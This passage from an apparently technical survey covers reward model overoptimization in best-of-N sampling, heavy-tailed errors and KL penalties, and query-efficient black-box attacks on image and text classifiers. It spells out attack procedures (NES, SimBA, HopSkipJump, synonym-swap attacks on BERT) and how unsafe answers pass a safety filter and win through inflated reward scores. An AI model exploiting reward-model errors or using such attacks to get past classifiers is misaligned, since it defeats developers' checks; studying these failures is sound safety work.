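For large s, the s² term outweighs the others, and it depends only on the spread of the errors. The true reward is multiplied only by s, so it decides the outcome only when the spreads are equal. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N under such errors converges to the level of true reward at which the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for bad answers, the search ends with a lower true reward than random selection, which is a case of the strong law. If it is largest for the best answers, the search reaches the highest possible true reward.

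According to Gui and colleagues, the most extreme scores generally go to the answers whose score distribution has the heaviest tail. If the tails have the same shape, the answers with the largest spread in scores win, and the true reward matters only if the spreads are also equal. A higher average score for good answers, which preference training tries to produce, therefore matters least at very large budgets.

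In the model by Yano and colleagues, wrong answers eventually win because their scores vary more. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one more than half the time. Ordinary pairwise accuracy therefore predicts whether accuracy rises or falls at first, while the tails of the score distributions determine what happens at large N. Accuracy can rise and later fall, or it can fall and later rise if correct answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, so a fall at small N does not prove that a larger search will fail.

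This case seems more realistic than heavy independent tails. In scores that Yano and colleagues collected from six reward models, correct answers had a higher average, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. These models may still work at practical budgets, because a large difference in averages can postpone the reversal to a budget larger than anyone uses.

### Heavy tails and KL penalties

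*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty that developers add in reinforcement learning can fail to limit the damage from those errors.

The construction moves a small amount of probability to extremely high scores. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. We then change the model so that 1% of its answers score above 1,000, keeping the relative probabilities the same among those answers and among the rest. The average score rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that the formula gives for choosing the better of two samples. If we instead make one answer in 10,000 score above 100,000, the average score rises by the same 15 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0024.

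This is because the divergence depends on how often the extreme answers now occur, multiplied by the logarithm of how much likelier they have become. Under a heavy tail, the required frequency falls faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence shrinks as t rises. But the logarithm grows with the square of t under a normal tail, so higher scores require more divergence.

If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a model can thus have an arbitrarily high average score, a divergence near zero and no more true reward than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on how training proceeds.

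Best-of-N is less exposed to this failure because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, whereas the first change above makes some answers ten million times likelier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if reward tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to a constant scale, the average winning score grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. With θ = 0.5, going from 1,000 to a million samples roughly quadruples the bound. Power laws like the one in the example have even heavier tails, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

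The bound is limited comfort because it applies to the proxy score. A winner with a moderately inflated score can be just as bad as one with a wildly inflated score. Kwa and colleagues also studied a form of selection closer to best-of-N, accepting only answers that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true reward, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to the base model's average. If the errors are independent and have tails lighter than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the accepted answers' average true reward grows without limit. Both results agree with those of Gui and colleagues, who assume that the true reward has a limit.

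Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random token strings were harder to interpret, though still compatible with a light tail. The researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences. If the best sequence had made up 1% of answers, the divergence would have exceeded 13 and the average score would have risen by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

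Earlier experiments found that optimising against small reward models lowers the true reward, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model makes normal errors with standard deviation 2, but only on answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Very high scores still come almost entirely from that middle range, so the true reward of the selected answers cannot keep growing. The paper gives the limit of that true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because the best answers within the range still have an advantage over the others.

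*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its scenarios, the size of the error depends on the true goal, and a lighter error tail makes the expected value of the goal fall to zero faster. A developer who finds a light tail in a reward model's scores has therefore ruled out one mechanism of failure, but not the one in which the error depends on quality.

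### Why tests cannot certify much larger budgets

Imagine two reward models that rank answers identically except for the highest-scoring millionth. In that small group, one reward model has excellent answers and the other has worthless ones. Gui and colleagues show that the difference in expected true reward between two such models is at most

(range of true reward) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

where δ is the share of answers on which they differ. This is the formula for rare bad answers again, with δ in place of e. At N = 1,000 the two models differ by at most 0.1% of the range, which no affordable experiment would detect. At N = 1,000,000 they can differ by 63% of it.

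The example works for any budget a developer tests, since some reward model behaves almost identically up to that budget and fails later. Gui and colleagues give a natural way for this to happen. If most errors are Gaussian but a tiny share come from a heavy-tailed distribution, results first improve as they would under purely Gaussian errors. They eventually return to the base model's average, because nearly all extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed share. Halving that share doubles the range of budgets over which the problem is guaranteed to stay hidden, but doesn't remove the problem.

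Repeating the test gives some protection. Suppose that testers run 300 separate best-of-N searches on randomly chosen prompts and find no bad winner. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate f at this budget is below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. This also limits the failure rate at somewhat larger budgets. Split a search with 10N candidates into ten batches of N. The overall winner is also the winner of its own batch, so a bad overall winner requires at least one bad batch winner. The failure rate at 10N is therefore at most

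1 − (1 − f)^10

which is 9.6% for f = 1%. At 100N the same argument allows a failure rate of 63%, and at 1,000N it allows practically any rate. The testers have to judge only 300 winners, but the system has to generate and score 300N answers. For a guarantee at some budget, they need many times that number of samples in total.

The guarantee also applies only to blind sampling. In an adaptive search, a kind of answer that appears in one in a million ordinary samples can become common after a few rounds.

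## How many queries attacks on classifiers need

Researchers who attack image classifiers count their queries, partly because commercial services charge for them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that a million queries to Clarifai's detector of explicit images would cost $2,400. Query counts are useful here because they measure how much a search gains by using earlier scores. Most come from experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual target is Inception v3, a classifier that reads each photograph as 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers.

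### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack usually tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Once the margin is below zero, the classifier gives a wrong answer. Without access to the classifier's weights, the attacker has to measure how each pixel value affects the margin.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this one pixel value at a time. They raised the value by a tiny amount h, queried the classifier, lowered it by h and queried again. If f is the quantity that the attack tries to lower, this gives

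slope ≈ (f(value + h) − f(value − h)) / 2h

Measuring every slope once takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time without measuring the rest. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the photograph, which left only 3,072 numbers to adjust. The attack produced a wrong label for 88.9% of 150 test photographs within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries per photograph.

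The task is much harder when the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. The researchers took a bagel photograph on which the first attack had failed and tried to make the classifier label it "grand piano", a label to which it had given a probability of 0.0006%. They succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

Ilyas and colleagues reduced these numbers by changing the whole image at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), works as follows:

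1. Draw a pattern of random noise as large as the image.
2. Query the image with a little of the pattern added, and again with the same amount subtracted.
3. Multiply the pattern by the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat with new patterns and average the results.
5. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that the average indicates, staying within the permitted change.

Patterns that improve the score get a positive weight and patterns that worsen it get a negative one, so the weighted average points roughly along the gradient. The researchers allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and chose the wrong label at random. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number ZOO needs to estimate a single full gradient.

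A rough estimate works because the attack needs only a small part of the gradient to be correct. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) moved a random 20% of the pixel values in the correct direction and the rest in random directions. One such step changed the label of more than 60% of the images.

The same paper proved that NES is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. In practice, the attacker knows that gradients at successive steps are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction), and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. The bandit attack, named after problems in which a player learns only the result of the chosen action, uses both facts. It carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next, corrects it with two queries at a time, and treats each block of 6 × 6 pixels as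 one. With at most 10,000 queries per image and any wrong label counting as success, it failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed 703 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES.

### Random search that keeps improvements

An attacker can also skip the gradient. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, presented SimBA, an attack that takes fewer than 20 lines of code:

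1. Pick one colour value of one pixel that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Raise it by a fixed amount and query the classifier. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls, and leave the value alone if it does not.
4. Continue until the label changes.

Raising or lowering the value helped the attack for 73% of randomly chosen pixel values, compared with 98% of low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image. The median image needed 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with low frequencies. When the attack had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, the medians rose to 7,038 and 4,854. The low-frequency version then failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the slower pixel version always succeeded. Restricting the search to promising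 changes makes it faster on most inputs, but can exclude the only changes that work on others.

Square Attack is another random search. It changes a randomly placed square patch at each step and, according to Javeri and colleagues, accepts only proposals that lower the loss. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes it as searching the corners of the permitted region, where each pixel value moves as far up or down as allowed.

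In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) use the same loop of proposing a change and keeping any improvement as the standard form of a score-based attack. If every proposal started from the original input instead of the current best one, this loop would be best-of-N sampling with early stopping.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores can tell whether a small change to an image helped, even if the label stays the same. Without scores, the attacker usually can't tell, because almost every small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label unchanged. Decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack avoid this problem by starting from an image that already has the wrong label and moving it towards the original.

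HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, gets more from each label by working where the label changes:

1. Search along the line between the misclassified image and the original for the point where the label switches, halving the remaining interval with each query.
2. Add many small random patterns to the image at that point and record which of them produce the wrong label.
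3. Average the patterns, reversing those that produced the correct label. The average points roughly towards the region of wrong labels.
4. Take a step in that direction and return to the first stage, now closer to the original.

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score from labels by adding random noise to an image many times and measuring how often the classifier still gave the chosen wrong label. An image keeps this label more often when it is deep inside the wrong region than when it is near the edge. The substitute score can guide a search, but computing each value takes many queries.

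Their experiments show how many more queries an attack needs when scores are missing, because the classifier, the permitted change and the goal stayed the same. The median was 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with labels alone. The more than 200-fold increase from the first figure to the last is specific to this method, and other label-only attacks need fewer queries. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that the best attacks before SimBA, among which they count the label-only Boundary Attack, needed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries.

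The table compares attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

| Attack | Feedback | Required label | Limit on the change | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Any wrong one | No fixed limit, average length 1.2 | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| NES | Scores | Any wrong one | Maximum per pixel value | 77.8% | 1,735 (mean) |
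| Bandit attack | Scores | Any wrong one | Maximum per pixel value | 95.4% | 1,117 (mean) |
| NES | Scores | Chosen in advance | 0.05 per pixel value | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| SimBA, pixels | Scores | Chosen in advance | Length at most 0.2 · √steps | 100% | 7,038 (median) |
| SimBA, low frequencies | Scores | Chosen in advance | Length at most 0.2 · √steps | About 97.5% | 4,854 (median) |
| NES, adapted | Top label and its score | Chosen in advance | 0.05 per pixel value | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
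| NES, adapted | Label only | Chosen in advance | 0.05 per pixel value | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The two means cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the most resistant images. The number of queries also depends on the classifier being attacked. The bandit attack needed 1,117 queries on average against Inception v3 but only 370 against VGG16, an older classifier.

### How the cost grows with the size of the input

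ZOO's full gradient takes two queries per input value, so its cost is proportional to the input's dimension d, the number of values in the input. A short calculation shows why SimBA gets by with far fewer. Suppose that the margin changes linearly within the region the attacker searches. Each successful step changes the image by a length ε in a random direction, where the slope is typically about 1/√d of the steepest slope. After T steps, the margin has fallen by roughly

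T · ε · (steepest slope) / √d

The steps are at right angles to one another, so the whole change has a length of only ε · √T. A single step of that length along the exact gradient would have lowered the margin by ε · √T times the steepest slope. Dividing one by the other gives

progress relative to the exact gradient ≈ √(T/d)

If the attacker may change the image by c times the smallest change that would fool the classifier, the attack needs only 1/c of the progress that the exact gradient would give. This takes about d/c² steps. For Inception v3, this is 268,203 steps if c = 1, about 2,700 if c = 10 and about 670 if c = 20. The measured counts are of the same order of magnitude as the last two figures. The number of steps still grows in proportion to the dimension d, but doubling the permitted change cuts it to a quarter.

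Guarantees that hold for any classifier are far weaker. Javeri and colleagues derive a bound for attacks that estimate gradients, in which the number of steps grows with the cube of the dimension. The bound assumes only that the loss cannot change arbitrarily fast. It guarantees that the attack reaches points where the loss is nearly flat, but the classifier may still classify those points correctly. Real classifiers are evidently much easier to attack than the worst case.

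Attackers also lower the dimension of the search by reducing the number of independent choices. ZOO does this with a coarse pattern, SimBA with low frequencies, and the bandit attack with blocks of pixels. A list of stylistic features that raise the score could do the same for a reward model, since a search would then choose among perhaps a few dozen features instead of all possible texts.

### From errors under random noise to the nearest error

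In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connected the error rate under random noise with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Take an image that the classifier gets right and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose that the boundary between correct and wrong labels is flat and lies at a distance D from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier therefore makes an error with probability

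error rate = P(Z > D/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Anyone who measures the error rate can solve this for D.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3σ |
| 1% | 2.3σ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ |

With 268,203 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is about 518σ from the original image. If 1% of noisy copies cause errors, the nearest error is more than 200 times closer to the original than a typical copy is. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion less than triples the distance from the original to the nearest error.

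Real boundaries are not flat, but a theorem about normal distributions implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error, whatever shape the error region has. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that the nearest errors of trained image classifiers were about as far away as the flat boundary predicts, and that training against one kind of error tended to reduce the other.

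This is the closest link in the classifier literature between blind sampling and deliberate attack. At an error rate of 1%, a blind search finds an error after about 100 noisy copies. That is enough for an attacker who doesn't need to stay close to the original, but the error is very far from it, so an attacker who has to keep the change invisible needs a more careful search.

The formula doesn't directly apply to a reward model, because a base model's answers are not normally distributed around a central answer. But it does illustrate how an adaptive search can be only a few steps from a failure that appears once in 100,000 random samples.

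### Text attacks within 50 queries

Attacks on text classifiers are closer to attacks on reward models. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use only the classifier's output label and can replace words with synonyms. One target was BERT, a language model often used for classification, which classified film reviews averaging 20 words as positive or negative.

All five label-only attacks in the comparison start by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes, then put back as many of the original words as they can. This succeeded on 90.7% of the reviews within 50 queries, and raising the budget to 150 queries increased the success rate only to 94.6%. The attacks used most of the additional queries to bring the altered text closer to the original. With LBA, the share of changed words fell from 14.0% to 12.1%. It fell further with other attacks,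 in one case from 25.2% to 14.4%.

Textfooler, an attack that does have access to scores, reached only 13.7% within 50 queries and 73.2% within 150. It uses the scores to rank the words by importance and then replaces them in that order. Preserving more of the text this way is a harder task, so the attack takes longer even though it has more information.

Many of these successes are questionable, however. GPT-4o, a larger language model used as a judge, labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly but only 66.2% of those altered by LBA. Ten volunteers labelled 70.4% of the altered reviews correctly in a similar test. Some of the synonyms had apparently changed the meaning of the review, and in those cases BERT's new label may have been correct. For long Yelp reviews of businesses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 94.7%.

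A second paper shows how much the limit on changes matters. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also attacked BERT on short film reviews, with 100 queries. In its tests, TextHoaxer, an older label-only attack that appears in both papers, succeeded on 37.0% of reviews and changed 4.9% of the words. In the LBA tests, also with 100 queries, TextHoaxer succeeded on 93.6% and changed 16.9%. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of BERT, but a stricter limit on changes in *PivotAttack* probably explains much of the gap.

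PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of these reviews. It keeps a few words fixed, changes others at random and records how often the label stays the same. If keeping "great" and "character" preserves a positive label under most changes, the attack targets those words. This frequency can serve as a score before the attack has found a successful example, provided the random changes sometimes flip the label.

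### An exploit with five features

Suppose a bad answer beats every good one only if it has five features, such as a confident tone, technical terms, an invented citation, numbered steps and a closing summary. Each feature appears independently in one sample in ten. A random answer has all five with probability 0.1^5, so blind sampling needs about 100,000 samples to find one.

Now let the score rise with each feature, and let the search keep every feature it finds. If it looks for them one at a time, it needs about ten samples for each, or 50 in all. If it redraws all the missing features at once, it needs about 22. For k features that each appear with probability p, the comparison is

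blind sampling: 1/p^k

one feature at a time: k/p

With one feature, blind sampling and adaptive search need the same number of samples. With two, blind sampling needs 100 and adaptive search needs 20. Each further feature multiplies the number of blind samples by ten but adds only ten samples to the adaptive search. Adaptive search therefore saves the most samples on exploits that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

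The gain disappears if the scorer is a checker that passes only the complete set. An answer with four features then fails just like an answer with none, so the search has to find all five by luck. Decision-based attacks on images don't have this problem because an attacker who wants an image classified as "dog" can start from any photograph of a dog. For a checker, the equivalent would be a wrong program that already passes all the tests, which is what the search is trying to find. A checker that reports how many tests a program has passed provides more information, since that number works like a score.

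Blind sampling also does better if part of the exploit is enough. About one sample in 117 has at least three of the five features, and the best of 1,000 samples almost always does. If three features are enough to beat the good answers, ordinary best-of-N will find the exploit without any feedback. The features may also occur together. If a base model writes one answer in 500 in the style of a consultant's report, and those answers always include all five features, blind sampling needs 500 samples on average.

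The figure of 50 depends on two further conditions. First, the search must be able to change one feature without losing the others. A program that edits or extends existing answers can do this, but best-of-N cannot. Second, each feature must raise the score by itself. If numbered steps lower the score until the technical terms are present, a search that accepts only improvements may discard the steps.

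### Why the image counts do not carry over directly

SimBA's median of 944 queries doesn't mean that a reward model is safe at N = 900. The tasks differ in several ways, some of which make a reward model easier to attack and others harder.

If making a pixel slightly brighter doesn't help an attacker, making it slightly darker often will. Text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount or in the opposite direction, and replacing one word can alter the meaning of the whole answer. Estimates based on tiny differences in score therefore have no direct counterpart for a finished text. Random search still carries over to text because it only needs candidates that can be compared.

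Best-of-N sampling also doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Most of the effort in the image attacks goes into keeping the change small, as do most of the later queries in the label-only attacks on film reviews. A bad answer can score higher than a good one without resembling it, so exploiting a reward model may take far fewer queries than making an invisible change to a photograph. But the search may also raise the score by improving the answer, which is not an exploit.

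Many exploits take more queries to find when the candidates must come from the base model. An image attack can set any pixel to any permitted value, so it can produce patterns that no camera would record. Best-of-N can only return what the base model writes, and adaptive searches that use the base model to write or extend their candidates share much of this restriction. Attackers who edit answers directly are not restricted in this way, so their query counts are better evidence of the reward model's weaknesses than of the risk in ordinary use.

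The threshold for success also differs. An attack on a classifier has to push the margin below zero, which is a fixed threshold, while an overrated answer has to outscore the best good answer, whose score also tends to rise with the budget. A bad answer may therefore not win even after hundreds of adaptive steps.

The effect of different kinds of feedback should carry over from classifiers to reward models better than the query counts do. An adaptive search can follow scores that rise gradually toward an error, whether the input is an image or a text. To find out how many queries this saves, researchers have to test reward models with the base model and search method that the system will use.

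## Experiments that increase the number of samples

Measuring how true reward changes with N requires reliable judgements of many winning answers, which are too expensive to collect from humans. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. Their language models are long outdated, but later studies of best-of-N still cite the curve they found.

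### A large reward model as the true judge

The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, holding out a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then ran best-of-N with each smaller model and scored the selected answers with the judge. In this setup, the smaller model's score is the proxy score and the judge's score is the true reward.

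The true reward rose at first and later fell. The results for reward models of different sizes followed the same kind of curve:

true reward = d · (a − b · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Gao and colleagues calculated this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. They set the base model's average reward to zero, so the curve starts at zero for N = 1. The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it.

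The peak is where the slope, a − 2bd, equals zero. This gives

d at the peak = a / 2b

true reward at the peak = a² / 4b

At twice that distance, d = a/b, the search does no better than a random answer. For large N, d² is close to log N − 1, so reaching a distance d takes about e^(d² + 1) samples.

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 samples. It is still 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million samples. If b is 0.2 instead, the peak moves from about 150 samples to about 1,400. The best N is thus very sensitive to b, but being off by a factor of a few lowers the true reward only slightly.

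Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it on searches with up to 60,000 samples. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and at a higher value. More training data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons, and the gains were less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments produced no explicit law for dataset size. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

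Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

The judge in these experiments is a reward model with the same architecture as the reward models it was used to train. When the judge shares an error with one of them, it scores the resulting answers as good, so quality might start to fall at a smaller N with human judges. The formula also can't hold for every N, because it predicts that quality falls without limit, and most measures of quality have a minimum.

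### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a model as the judge. Gui and colleagues used a public dataset with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge exam, short Python programs, and instructions with checkable requirements. Each prompt came with 32 answers from one of several language models. Thirteen reward models scored all the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

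A fixed pool of K scored answers is enough to calculate the result for every N up to K. Rank the answers from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank K). Best-of-N returns the answer at rank j if that answer is among the N drawn and the other N − 1 all rank below it. The probability of this is

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The expected correctness is the average over the pool with these weights. The top answer has a weight of N/K, so in a pool of 32 it wins 1/16 of the time at N = 2 and always at N = 32. The estimate for the largest budget therefore depends on a single answer per prompt.

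To find reward models at risk, Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in only 6 of the 65 pairings, all involving the Python task. Differences and falls in the table are in percentage points.

| Reward model | How often a correct program outscores a wrong one | Top four minus average | Best N | Fall from the best N to N = 32 |
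|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

The losses in the share of correct programs for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron range from 0.059 to 0.171 and remain significant after correction for the number of statistical tests. Only Eurus has a statistically supported rise followed by a fall, and its rise ends at two samples.

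For the four reward models in the table whose best N is 1, even the second sample does harm. These are also the four that rank a wrong program above a correct one more than half the time, which fits the condition Yano and colleagues gave for a second sample to help. So most of these failures occurred because the reward models, including the one with 340 billion parameters, ranked code poorly, and they had little to do with a large search finding rare errors.

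The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than the other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and they were more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and describe what it does. They resemble the long, confident draw 7 in the sky example, but comparing the two groups of programs doesn't prove that these features caused the high scores.

The same reward model could also be safe with one base model and harmful with another. When Eurus scored programs by Llama 3 8B, the four it scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average. With programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the best budget and N = 32. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some base models and did harm with others.

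### The math control

Gui and colleagues tested larger values of N on mathematics. They used the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level word problems, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each problem set, had a statistically supported fall up to N = 256.

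The researchers then removed the question from the input. With one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, the best budget for the competition problems dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6.0 points between N = 4 and N = 256. The change also moved the answer from the assistant's turn of the conversation to the user's turn, a format the reward model would not normally get, so the missing question may not have caused the drop by itself.

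Two more tests distinguished between these explanations. One replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the answer in the assistant's turn, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question. The measured drops were only 0.8 and 1.0 points, which could be due to chance. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the original failure, and the unusual format probably contributed a lot. A reward model that works at N = 256 can evidently fail at a much smaller N after a seemingly harmless change to its input format.

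### Budget caps on held-out prompts

A developer with correct answers for some prompts can use them to choose N, the number of samples. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's prompts in half. If the top four answers were worse than average in one half, they chose the N that worked best there and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. Then they swapped the halves.

In the six bad pairings, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with N = 32. The average gain across all 65 pairings was only 0.85 points, because most of the others had no loss to recover. A softer selection rule did about as well, with gains of 9.2 points in the six bad pairings and 0.7 points across all 65. For the four reward models whose best budget was one sample, the cap recovered the entire loss by setting N to 1, which effectively turns off the search.

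The split gave 130 halves, and in nine cases a cap chosen on one half produced a clear gain on the other. When one of these nine was compared with one of the other 121 at random, the tail measure rated the one from the nine as riskier 98.3% of the time, and ordinary pairwise accuracy did so 97.2% of the time. With only nine such cases, the difference could easily be chance. A measure that used only the spread of the highest scores, without checking correctness, scored 35.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

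Pairwise accuracy did so well because the reward models that failed were bad at ranking programs in general, not just the top-scoring ones. But a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail when N is large. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the reward model's errors were normally distributed but larger for worse answers, and it put 82.8% of pairs in the right order. The true reward still peaked at N = 32 and had fallen 0.6 points by N = 512, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73. Developers can reasonably use pairwise accuracy to exclude the worst reward models, but high accuracy doesn't show that the highest-scoring answers are good.

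### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Many systems remove answers that a safety model classifies as harmful, then return the highest-scoring answer that remains. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied how often the returned answer is an unsafe one that the filter missed.

Choose any threshold score. Let s be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The chance that an unsafe answer wins is then at least

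(1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N

and at most

1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − s − u)^N

The lower limit is the probability that at least one unsafe answer and no safe answer exceeds the threshold, because an unsafe answer must then win. The upper limit counts every search except those in which only safe answers exceed the threshold. With s = 0.1%, u = 1% and N = 100, an unsafe answer wins between 57% and 96% of the time. Other thresholds may give tighter limits.

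The risk therefore depends on how the reward model scores the unsafe answers that pass the filter, as well as on how often they pass. If their scores have a heavier upper tail than those of the safe answers, the chance that best-of-N selects an unsafe answer approaches 100% as N grows, however rare such answers are. Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times larger for the unsafe answers that pass than for the safe ones. The share of selected answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192.

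The effect was much milder with real models. The researchers collected 714 test prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each one 256 times. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, and treated another classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

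An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones. At N = 256, the first case made up 1.6% of returned answers with either reward model, and the second made up 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More samples help by supplying safe alternatives, but they hurt if the reward model tends to rank unsafe answers highest. When Beaver was the reward model, the winners' proxy score rose as N grew, while a separate language model rated them lower for safety and helpfulness combined, which fits the usual definition of inference-time reward hacking.

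As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling. It draws the returned answer at random from those that pass the filter, favouring high scores only to a limited degree. Suppose a random answer that passes is unsafe with probability k. The returned answer is then unsafe with a probability of at most

k + √( (R/β) · k · (1 − k) )

where R is the range of scores after cutting off extreme values, and the developer chooses β to set how strongly the method favours high scores. With k = 1% and R/β = 4, the limit is about 21%. This is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't get worse as N grows. The method also can't tell which of the passing answers are unsafe. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N.

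### A robot with an inaccurate simulator

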